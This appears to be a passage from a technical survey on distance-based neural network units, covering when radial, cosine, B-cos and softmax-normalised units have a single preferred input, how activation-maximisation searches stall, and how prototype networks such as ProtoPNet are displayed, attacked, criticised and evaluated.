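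A unit with activation φ(d(x, c)) peaks only at x = c if φ is strictly decreasing and d(x, c) is zero at c and positive everywhere else, because φ(d(x, c)) is then less than φ(0) for every other x. The function d needs no other property of a distance. For example, −d, 1/(1 + d) and exp(−d) all peak only at the centre. The city-block distance |x₁ − c₁| + |x₂ − c₂| works too, although its curves of equal activation are diamonds instead of circles. Adding a bias or multiplying the output by a positive number changes the height of the peak but not its position.

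If either condition fails, the unit may no longer have a single best input. The function exp(−max(0, d − 1)) is flat up to a distance of 1, so every input in that ball ties for the maximum. A distance that ignores one input coordinate leaves a line of best inputs, because that coordinate can take any value.

The function φ does not have to decrease everywhere, as long as it is highest at zero. Sapkota gives the example of the dissimilarity 0.9 + 0.1cos(2d) − exp(−d²), which sometimes falls as the distance d grows. A unit that outputs 1 minus this dissimilarity gives 1 at the centre and less everywhere else, so it still has a unique preferred input. But its output drops almost to 0 at a distance of 3.14 and rises again to 0.2 at 4.71, which creates a ring of local maxima around the centre. A search that starts at distance 4 ends on this ring.

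If φ increases with distance, the response is lowest at the centre. One example is √(1 + d²), which is common in surface fitting and has no maximum. Sapkota built layers of this kind, in which each unit outputs the distance itself plus a bias. Visualising such a unit requires searching for the input with the lowest activation, because the usual ascent would move away from the centre without end. A small activation in these units means closeness to a stored pattern by construction, but whether it can mean this in an ordinary network is disputed, as the first section mentioned.

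Sapkota also replaced the distance with a small trained network that has a single lowest point. If that point is not at zero, the unit's preferred input is the stored vector plus an offset, so a picture of the stored vector alone would not show the preferred input.

### The penalty inside a radial unit

Radial units and penalised searches are closely related. Multiplying out the squared distance between x and a vector w gives

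‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖²,

and halving and rearranging this gives

w·x − ½‖x‖² = ½‖w‖² − ½‖x − w‖².

The left side is the score a researcher maximises when visualising a dot-product unit with a squared penalty of strength λ = ½. The right side is a constant minus half the squared distance from w. For w = (3, 1), both sides equal 3 at the input (1, 1) and reach their maximum of 5 at (3, 1). Searching for the preferred input of a dot-product unit with this penalty is therefore the same as searching for the preferred input of a radial unit centred on w.

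For other strengths, the same calculation gives

w·x − λ‖x‖² = ‖w‖²/(4λ) − λ‖x − w/(2λ)‖²,

so choosing λ amounts to choosing a centre.

Taking the exponential of the first identity splits a radial unit into three factors:

exp(−½‖x − w‖²) = exp(−½‖w‖²) · exp(w·x) · exp(−½‖x‖²).

The factor exp(−½‖w‖²) is a constant. The factor exp(w·x), a dot-product unit with an exponential activation function, grows without limit. The penalty factor exp(−½‖x‖²) shrinks fast enough to outweigh that growth.

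The two searches give the same picture, but only for the radial unit does the network itself determine the picture's brightness. The radial unit's penalty applies whenever the network runs, so the input 2w gets a lower activation than w, and the next layer receives that lower activation. A dot-product unit gives 2w a higher activation than w in ordinary use. Its penalty exists only in the visualisation program, so the researcher chooses how bright the picture is. The designer of a radial unit also sets a limit by choosing the distance, but the trained network uses that limit, so a picture that reflects it is not misleading.

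If all inputs have the same length r, a dot-product unit and a radial unit with the same w rank them in the same order, because ‖x‖² is constant. Both units then have the best input r·w/‖w‖. With w = (3, 1) and r = 1, that input is (0.95, 0.32). It lies 2.16 from the centre w, and the radial unit exp(−‖x − w‖²) outputs only 0.009 there. A radial unit's centre is therefore its best input only if the unit can receive it, and a normalisation step just before the unit can prevent this.

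The constant ½‖w‖² can change which unit responds most strongly. Take two dot-product units with one input each and weights 1 and 3. At x = 1, the first unit's own weight, they output 1 and 3, so the second unit's response is larger. Subtracting ½‖w‖² from each changes the outputs to 0.5 and −1.5, making the first unit's response larger. Sapkota maps the regions in which each unit has the strongest response. With distances, each centre lies inside its own region, but with dot products, a unit's weights can lie in another unit's region.

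### Similarity measured by angle

Another common way to limit a response is to ignore the size of the input and compare directions only. The cosine similarity between x and w is

cos(x, w) = w·x / (‖w‖‖x‖).

Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 exactly when x is a positive multiple of w. The best inputs therefore form a ray from the origin, excluding the origin itself, where the formula would divide by zero. For w = (3, 1), the inputs (0.3, 0.1), (3, 1) and (300, 100) all score 1, and (1, 1) scores 0.89. In Sapkota's test with the fading image patch, cosine similarity did not distinguish fainter from brighter versions of the blob, and only the distance picked out the blob itself.

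*Metric as Transform* also contains a way to restore a single peak to a comparison of angles. It first maps the input onto a sphere with one extra dimension, using the projection that mapmakers call stereographic. For a single number x, one version of the map is

x → (2x, x² − 1)/(x² + 1),

which places every number at a different point of a circle. The number 2 lands at (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between this point and the image of x is 0.8 at x = 1, 1 at x = 2 and 0.91 at x = 4, and it approaches 0.6 as x grows without limit. Only x = 2 gives 1, because the size of the input now affects the angle.

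Researchers can also use the cosine as a search objective, which is natural when they know only the direction of a feature and not its size. For example, *Probing the Probes* trained simple classifiers to recognise 148 concepts, such as "horse", from a network's activations, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without it for each. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly, and in that case making the weights longer always improves the fit slightly, so no finite weights are best. The ReLU unit has the same problem with its input. The paper therefore kept only the direction of the weights.

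A search can then look for activations h that point along such a direction v by maximising cos(h, v). The gradient of cos(h, v) with respect to h is always at right angles to h, so small steps turn h towards v without making it noticeably longer. From (1, 3), a search for the direction (3, 1) ends close to (3, 1), and from (2, 6) it ends close to (6, 2). Since (3, 1) and (6, 2) both score 1, the cosine objective keeps the activations from growing without limit, but the length of the result depends on the starting point.

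A B-cos unit puts the size back. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed it to make the weights of a trained network resemble the patterns it looks for. The unit computes

‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sgn(cos(x, w)),

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum whose weights have length 1. A larger B suppresses inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. An input 45 degrees away keeps 71% of the largest output for its length if B = 1, 50% if B = 2, and 12.5% if B = 6.

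Böhle and his co-authors describe the output as bounded because it cannot exceed ‖x‖, which it reaches only if x and w are aligned. That bound grows with the length of the input, so the unit has a single best input only among inputs of a fixed length. With w = (3, 1) and B = 2, the aligned input (3, 1) gives 3.16, but the less well aligned input (10, 10) gives 11.3. Adding layers doesn't change this, because multiplying the input by 10 keeps the angles the same and multiplies every layer's output by 10. Any class score that is positive for some input therefore has no upper limit.

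Böhle and colleagues encode pictures in a way that nearly fixes the input's length anyway. In the usual encoding a black pixel is three zeros, so it cannot add to the output. They therefore store each pixel as six numbers: the red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them. A pixel's length then ranges only from 1.22 for mid-grey to 1.73 for black, white or a fully saturated colour, so valid pictures of a given size differ little in length and the unit's bound is almost the same for all of them.

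### A unit that mixes alignment and distance

Bouhsine (2026), in *No More DeLuLu*, proposes a unit that rewards an input both for pointing along the weights and for being close to them:

E(w, x) = (w·x)² / (‖w − x‖² + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Far from the weights, the squared size of the input cancels between the top and the bottom, and the output approaches ‖w‖²cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and w. The response is therefore bounded, and Bouhsine states that its maximum is at x = w, with the value ‖w‖⁴/ε.

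The unit has exactly one best input, but it is not w. Bouhsine argues that the output is largest at x = w because the denominator is smallest there, but the numerator is still rising at that point. His formula for the gradient gives (2‖w‖²/ε)w at x = w, and the gradient of a smooth function must be zero at a maximum.

To find the true peak, write x as αw plus a part at right angles to w. That part adds to the denominator without affecting the numerator, so the best input has none of it. The output is then

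α²‖w‖⁴ / ((1 − α)²‖w‖² + ε).

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives either α = 0, where the output is 0, or

(1 − α)‖w‖² + ε = 0, so α = 1 + ε/‖w‖².

The preferred input is therefore (1 + ε/‖w‖²)w, and the highest output is ‖w‖⁴/ε + ‖w‖². With w = (3, 1) and ε = 1, the unit outputs 100 at (3, 1) and 110 at (3.3, 1.1).

If ε is much smaller than ‖w‖², the error hardly matters, and a picture of w shows the right pattern whatever the size of ε because the peak lies in the same direction as w. The error may matter more for noisy inputs, for which Bouhsine recommends an ε proportional to the number of inputs times the noise variance. If ε equalled ‖w‖², the preferred input would be 2w, with twice the output that w gives.

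The layers of Bouhsine's networks also add a bias b to the dot product before squaring it, which moves the peak to (1 + ε/(‖w‖² + b))w. If b = −‖w‖², there is no peak, and the output approaches ‖w‖² without reaching it as the input moves away along the line through w.

Gradient ascent may not find the maximum even when it is unique. Without a bias, the numerator makes the output zero wherever w·x = 0 and positive on both sides of that plane. A search that starts on the far side from w cannot reach the peak by small uphill steps, because the output would first have to fall to zero. The far side has no peak, so the search keeps moving away from the origin while the output rises slowly towards ‖w‖². For w = (3, 1) and ε = 1, the output is 2.4 at −w and approaches 10 further out, compared with 110 at the true peak. If the starting points are random noise centred on zero, half of them lie on the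 far side.

### When units compete

Even a radial unit can lose its single peak if the network rescales its output by comparing it with other units. Designers do this because distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be large and similar, so plain Gaussian units all output almost nothing. Sapkota ran into the problem when building a layer that works like a dictionary. Each unit stores a centre, called a key, and a value, and the layer outputs a mixture of the values weighted by how similar the input is to each key. Ideally, each unit would respond most strongly when the input equals its key.

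Sapkota first tried subtracting the smallest distance from all the distances, dividing by their spread, and taking the exponential. The unit with the nearest centre has an adjusted distance of zero, so it outputs exactly 1. Every input closer to a unit's centre than to any other centre is therefore a best input for that unit, however far away it is.

Another way is the softmax. Take two units with one input and centres 0 and 1, and a temperature of 1. (The temperature τ divides the distances before the exponential, and a low one makes the competition sharper.) With squared distances, the unit centred on 0 outputs

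exp(−x²) / (exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²)) = 1/(1 + exp(2x − 1)).

The x² terms cancel, leaving a dot-product unit with a sigmoid. Its output is 0.73 at its own centre and 0.99998 at x = −5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as x decreases. Since ‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖², all the units share the term ‖x‖², the penalty that gave each of them a peak. The softmax removes this term because it depends only on differences between units.

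A unit with competitors on both sides has a peak, but often not at its own centre. With centres at −1, 0 and 1, the middle unit peaks at 0. If the rightmost centre moves from 1 to 2, the middle unit's peak shifts to 0.38, away from the nearer competitor at −1.

With plain distances, the unit centred on 0 outputs 1/(1 + exp(|x| − |x − 1|)). For every x at or below 0, the difference of distances is −1, so the output is at its maximum of 0.73. The centre is now a best input, but so is every point to its left. If the other centres lie in several directions, only the unit's own centre reaches the maximum, though the output there may be only slightly higher than elsewhere. With centres (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unit at (0, 0) outputs 0.58 at its centre and approaches 0.50 far away in the direction (−1, −1).

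Sapkota's solution is to add a unit with a constant distance ε (a different constant from Bouhsine's). This adapts an earlier idea by Miller that lets an attention layer attend to nothing. When the input is further than ε from every centre, the extra unit has the largest softmax output, and the other outputs fall towards zero as the input moves further away. Rashid and colleagues' extra class for unfamiliar inputs works similarly, except that its score grows, whereas in Sapkota's method the other units' scores shrink. Sapkota also uses the extra unit to reject inputs unlike any centre. The table compares the options for the unit centred on 0, with a competitor at 1, τ = 1 and ε = 1.

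| Normalisation | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = −5 | Best inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, exp(−x²) | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0 only |
| Distances shifted and divided by their spread | 1 | 1 | every x below 0.5 |
| Softmax, squared distances | 0.73 | 0.99998 | none |
| Softmax, plain distances | 0.73 | 0.73 | every x up to 0 |
| Softmax, plain distances, ε unit | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0 only |
| Softmax, squared distances, ε unit | 0.58 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | about −0.39 only |

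The triangle inequality proves that, with plain distances, the ε unit always restores a single peak at the centre, for any number of units. Let d₁ be the distance from the input to the unit's own centre c₁, and dᵢ the distance to another centre cᵢ. Dividing the softmax formula through by exp(−d₁/τ) shows that one over the unit's output is

1 + Σ exp((d₁ − dᵢ)/τ) + exp((d₁ − ε)/τ),

where the sum runs over the other centres. The output is highest where this expression is lowest. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from x to cᵢ is no longer than the detour through c₁, so dᵢ ≤ d₁ + ‖c₁ − cᵢ‖. Each difference d₁ − dᵢ is therefore at least −‖c₁ − cᵢ‖, and it equals that value at x = c₁. All the terms in the sum reach their lowest values together at the centre. The last term rises with d₁, so it is lowest at the centre and nowhere else. The whole expression is thus smallest only at x =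 c₁, which is the unit's one preferred input. The last term also grows without limit as the input moves away, so the output falls to zero in every direction.

The proof fails for squared distances, which do not obey the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. With squared distances, the ε unit still guarantees exactly one best input, because the expression above becomes a sum of convex functions, one of which curves upwards in every direction. But the best input moves from the centre, away from nearby competitors. In the table it lies at −0.39, where the output is 0.63, compared with 0.58 at the centre. At a temperature of 0.1 the shift is smaller, with the best input at −0.11.

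A low temperature has the drawback of making the response almost flat around the unit's centre. With plain distances, ε = 1 and τ = 0.1, the unit centred on 0 outputs 0.9999 at x = 0, 0.993 at x = −0.5 and 0.5 at x = −1. The centre is still the only best input, but a search that stops when the activation hardly rises may stop well short of it.

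## What the best input looks like in deeper layers

The centre of a radial unit in the first layer has one number for each input value, so a researcher can display it directly as a picture, without any search. In a deeper layer, the centre has one number for each unit in the layer below, so it describes a pattern of hidden activations, which are the outputs of units between the network's input and its final output. To turn this centre into a picture, a researcher has to find an input that produces the pattern, and there may be no such input or a great many.

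### Centres that no input produces

Suppose the layer below applies a ReLU to each of two inputs and outputs h = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)). A radial unit on top of it has the centre c = (1, −1) and outputs exp(−‖h − c‖²). The unit would output 1 at h = (1, −1), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The nearest h that any input can produce is (1, 0), at a distance of 1 from the centre, and there the unit outputs e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Both (1, 0) and (1, −5) produce this h, because the ReLU turns every negative number into 0. The best inputs are therefore all the points (1, t) with t at most 0, which form a half-line, even though the response has a single peak as a function of h.

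Other centres on the same layer behave differently.

| Centre | Nearest h that an input can produce | Highest response | Best inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) only |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, t) for every t ≤ 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.37 | (1, t) for every t ≤ 0 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0.14 | (s, t) for every s ≤ 0 and t ≤ 0 |

The units with centres (1, 0) and (1, −1) have exactly the same best inputs, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from pictures of those inputs, although their highest responses differ. A radial unit never outputs more than 1, so if a search ends at 0.37, the centre may be out of reach or the search may have stalled. A ReLU unit has no highest possible activation, so its search results cannot be checked in this way. A radial unit can still be interpreted when its centre is out of reach. For example, the response of the unit with centre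 (1, −1) falls steadily as the second hidden activation rises from 0, so the unit responds most when the first hidden activation is 1 and the second is 0.

A centre without negative numbers can be unreachable too, especially if the layer below has more units than the input has numbers. The layer in the earlier tent example turns a number x into max(0, x) and max(0, −x), at least one of which is always zero, so no input produces the centre (1, 1). The nearest points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which come from x = 1 and x = −1. The unit outputs 0.37 at both inputs and 0.14 at x = 0, so it has two separate peaks, and which one a search finds depends on where it starts. No input exactly matches a centre outside the set of activation patterns that a network's hidden units can jointly produce, which *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) calls the "neural manifold".

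A radial unit with only ReLU layers below it always has a best input. These layers divide the input space into finitely many regions and map each one to a flat-sided set that includes its edges. One of these sets must therefore contain a point nearest to the unit's centre. With sigmoid layers, a best input may not exist, because their outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the centre is (1, 0.5), for example, the response gets closer to 1 as the first input grows but never reaches it. Limiting the pixels to a fixed range restores a maximum.

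Some layers can produce any pattern. A transformer layer, for example, outputs x + f(LN(x)), where x is its input and LN is layer normalisation. The normalisation keeps f(LN(x)) below a fixed size, so for any vector we want, some x makes the sum equal to it. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove this for every continuous f, and show that for a non-negligible share of possible weights, two-layer ReLU networks cannot produce every pattern.

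The proof lets x take any value, but a prompt to a language model consists of words from a fixed list. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's hidden activations while it runs, almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt could produce. A centre that training could place anywhere in the hidden space would probably be unreachable for the same reason. Image files of a given size are also finite in number, so an exact match is unlikely for them too. In practice, it matters more how close some input can come.

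### Why the search stalls

Even when the centre is reachable, plain gradient ascent on a radial unit usually fails. Suppose a first-layer unit takes a 28-by-28-pixel image, and every pixel of both the centre and the starting image is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two such pixels is 1/6 on average, so the expected squared distance over all 784 pixels is 784/6, or about 131. The unit's response is then about e⁻¹³¹, which is near 10⁻⁵⁷, and the gradient has a length of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁶. Both are far below the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds them to zero and the image never changes.

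More random starts do not help. The squared distance would have to fall below about 104 for the computed response to be nonzero, and its standard deviation is only about 5.5, so a start that close is extremely rare.

Dividing the squared distance by a width makes the search possible but makes the unit less selective. With a width of 131, the unit outputs 0.37 for a typical random image. But it also outputs 0.94 for a picture that differs from the centre by 0.1 at every pixel, compared with 0.0004 without the division. *Metric as Transform* describes a similar trade-off for its softmax units, where a high temperature smooths the gradients during training and a low one gives sharp boundaries.

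The better remedy is to keep the unit unchanged and use gradient ascent to maximise the logarithm of its response, −‖x − c‖². Twenty steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance between x and c from 11.4 to 0.13, where the unit outputs 0.98. The program must compute this objective directly from the distance, because if the computer has rounded the response to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity.

The search can also minimise the distance instead of its square. The gradient then has a length of 1 everywhere except at the centre, where it is undefined. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves 0.1 at a time, takes about 114 steps to reach the centre, and then jumps back and forth across it unless the steps shrink.

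Neither objective fully solves the problem in a deeper layer. The gradient of −‖h − c‖² with respect to the input is

2Jᵀ(c − h),

where J is the table of slopes of the hidden activations with respect to the input values. Taking the logarithm removes the tiny factor that came from the exponential, but the slopes in J can still be zero. In the example with centre (1, −1), a search that starts at (−1, 2) with step size 0.1 lowers the second number to about −0.02 and then stops. The first number never moves, because its ReLU is inactive, and the unit outputs 0.14 instead of the 0.37 it could reach.

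A search that starts at (0.5, 2) ends near (1, −0.02), and one that starts at (0.5, −3) ends near (1, −3). Both endpoints give the highest possible response, so the second number in the result depends only on where the search began and how large its steps were.

The backward leaky slope that Linse and colleagues used would let the first number in the stalled search change. But with a slope of 0.1, it would also lower the second number by 0.02 per step for as long as the search ran, because the hidden activation stays at 0 while the centre's value is −1.

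### Using a real patch as the centre

The best-known networks with distance-based units in a deep layer are prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing it with stored examples called prototypes, their name for centres. An early version by Li and co-authors used a decoder, a second network trained to turn hidden vectors back into pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. They used a different method in ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), which they tested on photographs of 200 bird species.

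ProtoPNet passes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels through the layers of an ordinary image classifier. The result is a grid of 7 by 7 hidden vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers and each describing one part of the picture. The last of these layers uses a sigmoid, so all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Each species has ten prototypes, and a prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network computes the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 vectors and turns it into the score

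log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. It keeps the highest of the 49 scores, and a final layer adds up the weighted scores of all the prototypes for each species. In one example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is tiny, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

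The score decreases with distance whenever ε is less than 1, so it has a single peak at the prototype, like a Gaussian. Far from the prototype, its gradient is much easier to use than a Gaussian's. The table uses ε = 0.0001.

| Squared distance | Gaussian exp(−d²) | ProtoPNet score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 131 | 10⁻⁵⁷ | 0.0076 |

Chen's group train the network in three stages. First, they train the prototypes together with the layers below. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, one penalty draws some part of each picture towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes all its parts away from the prototypes of other species. At this point there may be no picture that can produce a given prototype. In the second stage, called projection, they replace each prototype with the nearest hidden vector from a training picture of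 the same species. In the third, they adjust the weights of the final layer.

Projection solves the reachability problem by making the prototype exactly match at least one part of a real photograph. That photograph gets the highest possible score, so the best dataset example is also a best input, though not the only one. A picture gets the same score if the matching vector appears anywhere in the grid, and the layers below may turn other pictures into the same vector.

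Moving the prototypes might change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the change in class scores. If projection moves the prototypes only a little, the winning class's score falls by at most m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other class's score rises by more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a constant between 0 and 1 from the theorem's conditions. With ten prototypes per class, the limit is always above 10·log 2, or about 6.9, so the theorem guarantees an unchanged answer only for pictures on which the winning species leads by more than about 14. In practice, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same classifier without prototypes.

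To display a prototype, Chen's group take the photograph it came from, enlarge the 7-by-7 grid of scores to the photograph's size, and show the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. They contrast ProtoPNet, which uses the comparison with the prototype when it classifies, with activation maximisation, which explains a network after training by a separate procedure.

### Close in hidden space, different to the eye

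The rectangle explains a decision only if the distance between hidden vectors agrees with the similarity a viewer sees. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet should rate two patches as similar exactly when they look alike to a person. Otherwise, to know why the network matched the patches, a viewer would need to understand the hidden vectors, which nobody can read directly. They tested both directions of this condition on ProtoPNets they trained on the same bird photographs.

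One experiment started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched the bird's head. Gradient ascent on the pixels then raised the prototype's score on another part of the bird and lowered it on the head. No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 256 brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice. The best match moved from the head to the stomach, often with a very high score, and the network still named the right species in the examples shown. The attack succeeded for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

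This is activation maximisation of a distance-based unit within a small box around a photograph. The unit's single best hidden vector comes from a real picture of a head, yet the search ended with an image of a stomach with some speckle. Adversarial noise therefore affects distance-based units as well as dot-product classifiers, because it acts through the layers below the units.

The other experiment tested whether patches that look alike to people also get similar scores. Hoffmann's group applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts, to the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species. The networks classified 80% to 82% of the test pictures correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% of the original pictures. Scores for the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply without the artefacts. The networks had learned to use the compression as a clue, but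 this was not visible in the displayed patches, which showed plausible bird parts. This result matters more in practice than the other, since the problem can arise without anyone attacking the network. Medical images from different hospitals could differ in a similar way.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on deliberately perturbed pictures cut the attack's success rate to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. Compressing a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, worked better against the JPEG problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on compressed pictures and 76% to 78% on uncompressed ones, and the scores became much less erratic, though the problem did not disappear.

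### Replies and later work

One option is to leave out the layers below. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) shows that most deep prototype networks are related to classifiers made of radial units, and proves robustness guarantees for shallow versions. The triangle inequality gives a simple guarantee of this kind. If an input lies at distance 1 from one centre and 3 from another, any change to the input shorter than 1 leaves the first centre nearer. In a deep network the same argument applies to the hidden vector, but a tiny change to the pixels can move that vector a long way.

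Another reply is to keep the layers but make them reversible. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, trace much of the gap to layers that map quite different pictures to the same hidden vector. Their network, ProtoFlow, uses a normalising flow, a network whose every step can be undone, so each hidden vector leads back to one picture. That picture may still be unrecognisable. In an earlier attempt of this kind, by Peters, the stored points looked like noise when turned back into pictures, and that work showed the nearest training pictures instead. ProtoFlow stores each prototype as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point, and displays pictures drawn from that distribution. Its accuracy is comparable to that of other prototype networks. Reversibility prevents two pictures from sharing a hidden vector, but pictures that look alike can still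 have distant vectors.

The few patches on display may also not account for the decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) uses a counter-example to show that listing only the most activated prototypes can mislead, and proposes explanations that provably suffice for the decision. Distances help prove this. If two prototypes are 2 apart and a hidden vector lies 0.1 from one of them, it must lie between 1.9 and 2.1 from the other, which limits the other's score. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. These guarantees apply to the hidden vectors, so they do not show whether a prototype looks to people like the patch it matches.

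Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much the displayed examples matter. They took bird classifiers of a later type, which compares vectors by angle instead of distance, and replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from photographs of cars. After some retraining, the two larger models still recognised 83.6% and 85.7% of the birds, compared with 86.1% and 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest model lost more, falling from 84.5% to 77.8%. So projection guarantees that a real picture can produce the centre, but not that the picture is relevant to the task. A likely reason is that the classifier uses its prototypes as landmarks, and many arbitrary landmarks can locate a hidden vector about as well as meaningful ones, much as distances from a few known points locate an input. Baniecki and Biecek deliberately manipulated the models, so their result does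 not show that ordinary training produces irrelevant prototypes, but it does show that good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are relevant.

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers on these networks, published between 2019 and 2025, and list the gap between human and network judgements of similarity among the unresolved problems. In one of their examples, a network gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite unlike the bird. They add that a rectangular patch usually contains several things, so a viewer cannot tell whether the network matched its colour, shape or texture. Showing several patches for each prototype narrows this down, but the viewer still has to guess the common feature. For one network that combines several kinds of data over time, nobody can turn the prototypes back into readable inputs.

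*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still uses projection, moving every prototype to the nearest training patch of its class. Its title refers to neural collapse, the tendency of a class's hidden vectors to crowd together late in training. If they do, several prototypes of one class could end up with almost the same vector. *Diverse by Design* (2026) introduces a measure of this redundancy and reports that existing interpretability measures do not assess it directly.

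*Engram Memory Network* (2026) tries to measure whether prototypes look right by comparing them with the pictures they were chosen for. It uses two automatic measures of visual similarity and reports an average improvement of 17% over the best earlier network across five datasets. Its designers would have preferred human judges but found them impractical. Both measures compare the hidden activations of another network, so they may share some of the weaknesses that Hoffmann's group found.

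*ProtoSSL* (2026) uses human judges to compare prototypes taken from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The judges preferred the prototypes of a network that first learned from unlabelled recordings to those of a network trained directly on the diagnoses, although the first network's predictions were slightly less accurate. Training for accuracy alone may therefore favour prototypes that people find less typical, but whether a prototype looks typical is a separate question from whether the network matched it for the right reason.

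## How networks built from distance-based units perform

The prototype networks in the previous section put distance-based units on top of an ordinary classifier and lost only a few points of accuracy. Fewer researchers have replaced weighted sums with distances inside the network, and their experiments are smaller. Many of the units they tested do not peak at their centre, so the accuracies may not apply to units that do.

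### Distances in place of weighted sums

In *Metric as Transform*, Sapkota trained a two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each first-layer unit computes either a weighted sum or a distance ‖x − w‖ plus a bias. The results pass through batch normalisation, layer normalisation and the ELU activation function, and a linear layer computes the class scores. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent.

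| First layer | 5 units | 100 units | 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 81.17 | 88.42 | 89.72 |
| L2 distance | 77.84 | 86.16 | 87.67 |
| L1 (city-block) distance | 76.98 | 85.36 | 87.02 |
| Stereographic map | 80.90 | 88.23 | 89.32 |
| Learned convex function | 88.29 | 88.48 | 88.49 |

With 500 units, the L2 network is about two points less accurate than the linear one. Accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, so the gap is not due to chance. The stereographic map, which places inputs on a sphere before comparing them, closes most of the gap.

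In the last row, a small bowl-shaped network replaces the distance, and Sapkota trained it along with the rest. It does very well with five units, but each unit has a network inside it, so comparing it with five weighted sums is not fair. Small networks without the bowl shape scored lower at every layer size. Sapkota suggests they did worse because they are not a form of distance, but adds that ruling out other explanations would take more experiments.

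Sapkota could not train these networks efficiently without normalisation, because each unit would output nearly the same number for every input. The distance between two random 28-by-28 pictures is about 11.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Normalisation subtracts the common part and stretches the small differences that remain.

In the second experiment, Sapkota replaced the weighted sums in ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional classifier, with distances and trained each version for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The L2 version reached 93.06% accuracy, the stereographic version 92.71% and the ordinary version 92.8%. These are the best of four runs, and the L2 and ordinary versions differ by only 26 of the 10,000 test pictures, so there is no clear difference between them. The experiment does show that distances can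 work in a 20-layer network.

Neither experiment shows how well a network does with single-peaked units, which respond most when the input is at their centre. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number t into e^t − 1, so its output always rises with its input. In the Fashion-MNIST network, a unit's output is therefore lowest when the input is close to its centre relative to the other centres. The final layer can reverse this with a negative weight, so that closeness favours a class, but it doesn't have to. A standard ResNet follows each convolution with a ReLU, and if Sapkota kept it, the ReLU would set the responses of the closest matches to zero. The accuracies do show that distances carry about as much useful information as weighted sums.

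### Networks that store examples

Sapkota's dictionary network comes closer to that design. In its simplest version, the keys (the units' centres) are random training pictures, the values are their labels, and there is no training. Each stored picture adds to the score for its own class, and adds less the farther it is from the input. The table shows the average test accuracy over 20 random choices of pictures.

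| Stored pictures | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.48% | 37.75% |
| 200 | 76.40% | 67.75% |
| 1,000 | 85.61% | 72.60% |
| 5,000 | 88.56% | 73.96% |
| 20,000 | 89.43% | 74.43% |

Ten random pictures cover only six or seven of the ten classes on average, which partly explains the first row. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 pictures adds less than a percentage point on either dataset. The largest network stores 15.7 million numbers, but an ordinary linear classifier with 7,840 trained weights does better on MNIST, at about 92%.

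Even in this version the units do not have a single peak, because it uses the shifted distances described earlier. The later version with the extra ε unit gives every unit one preferred input, but the paper's accuracy tables do not include it, so they contain no result for a trained network whose units all peak at their centres.

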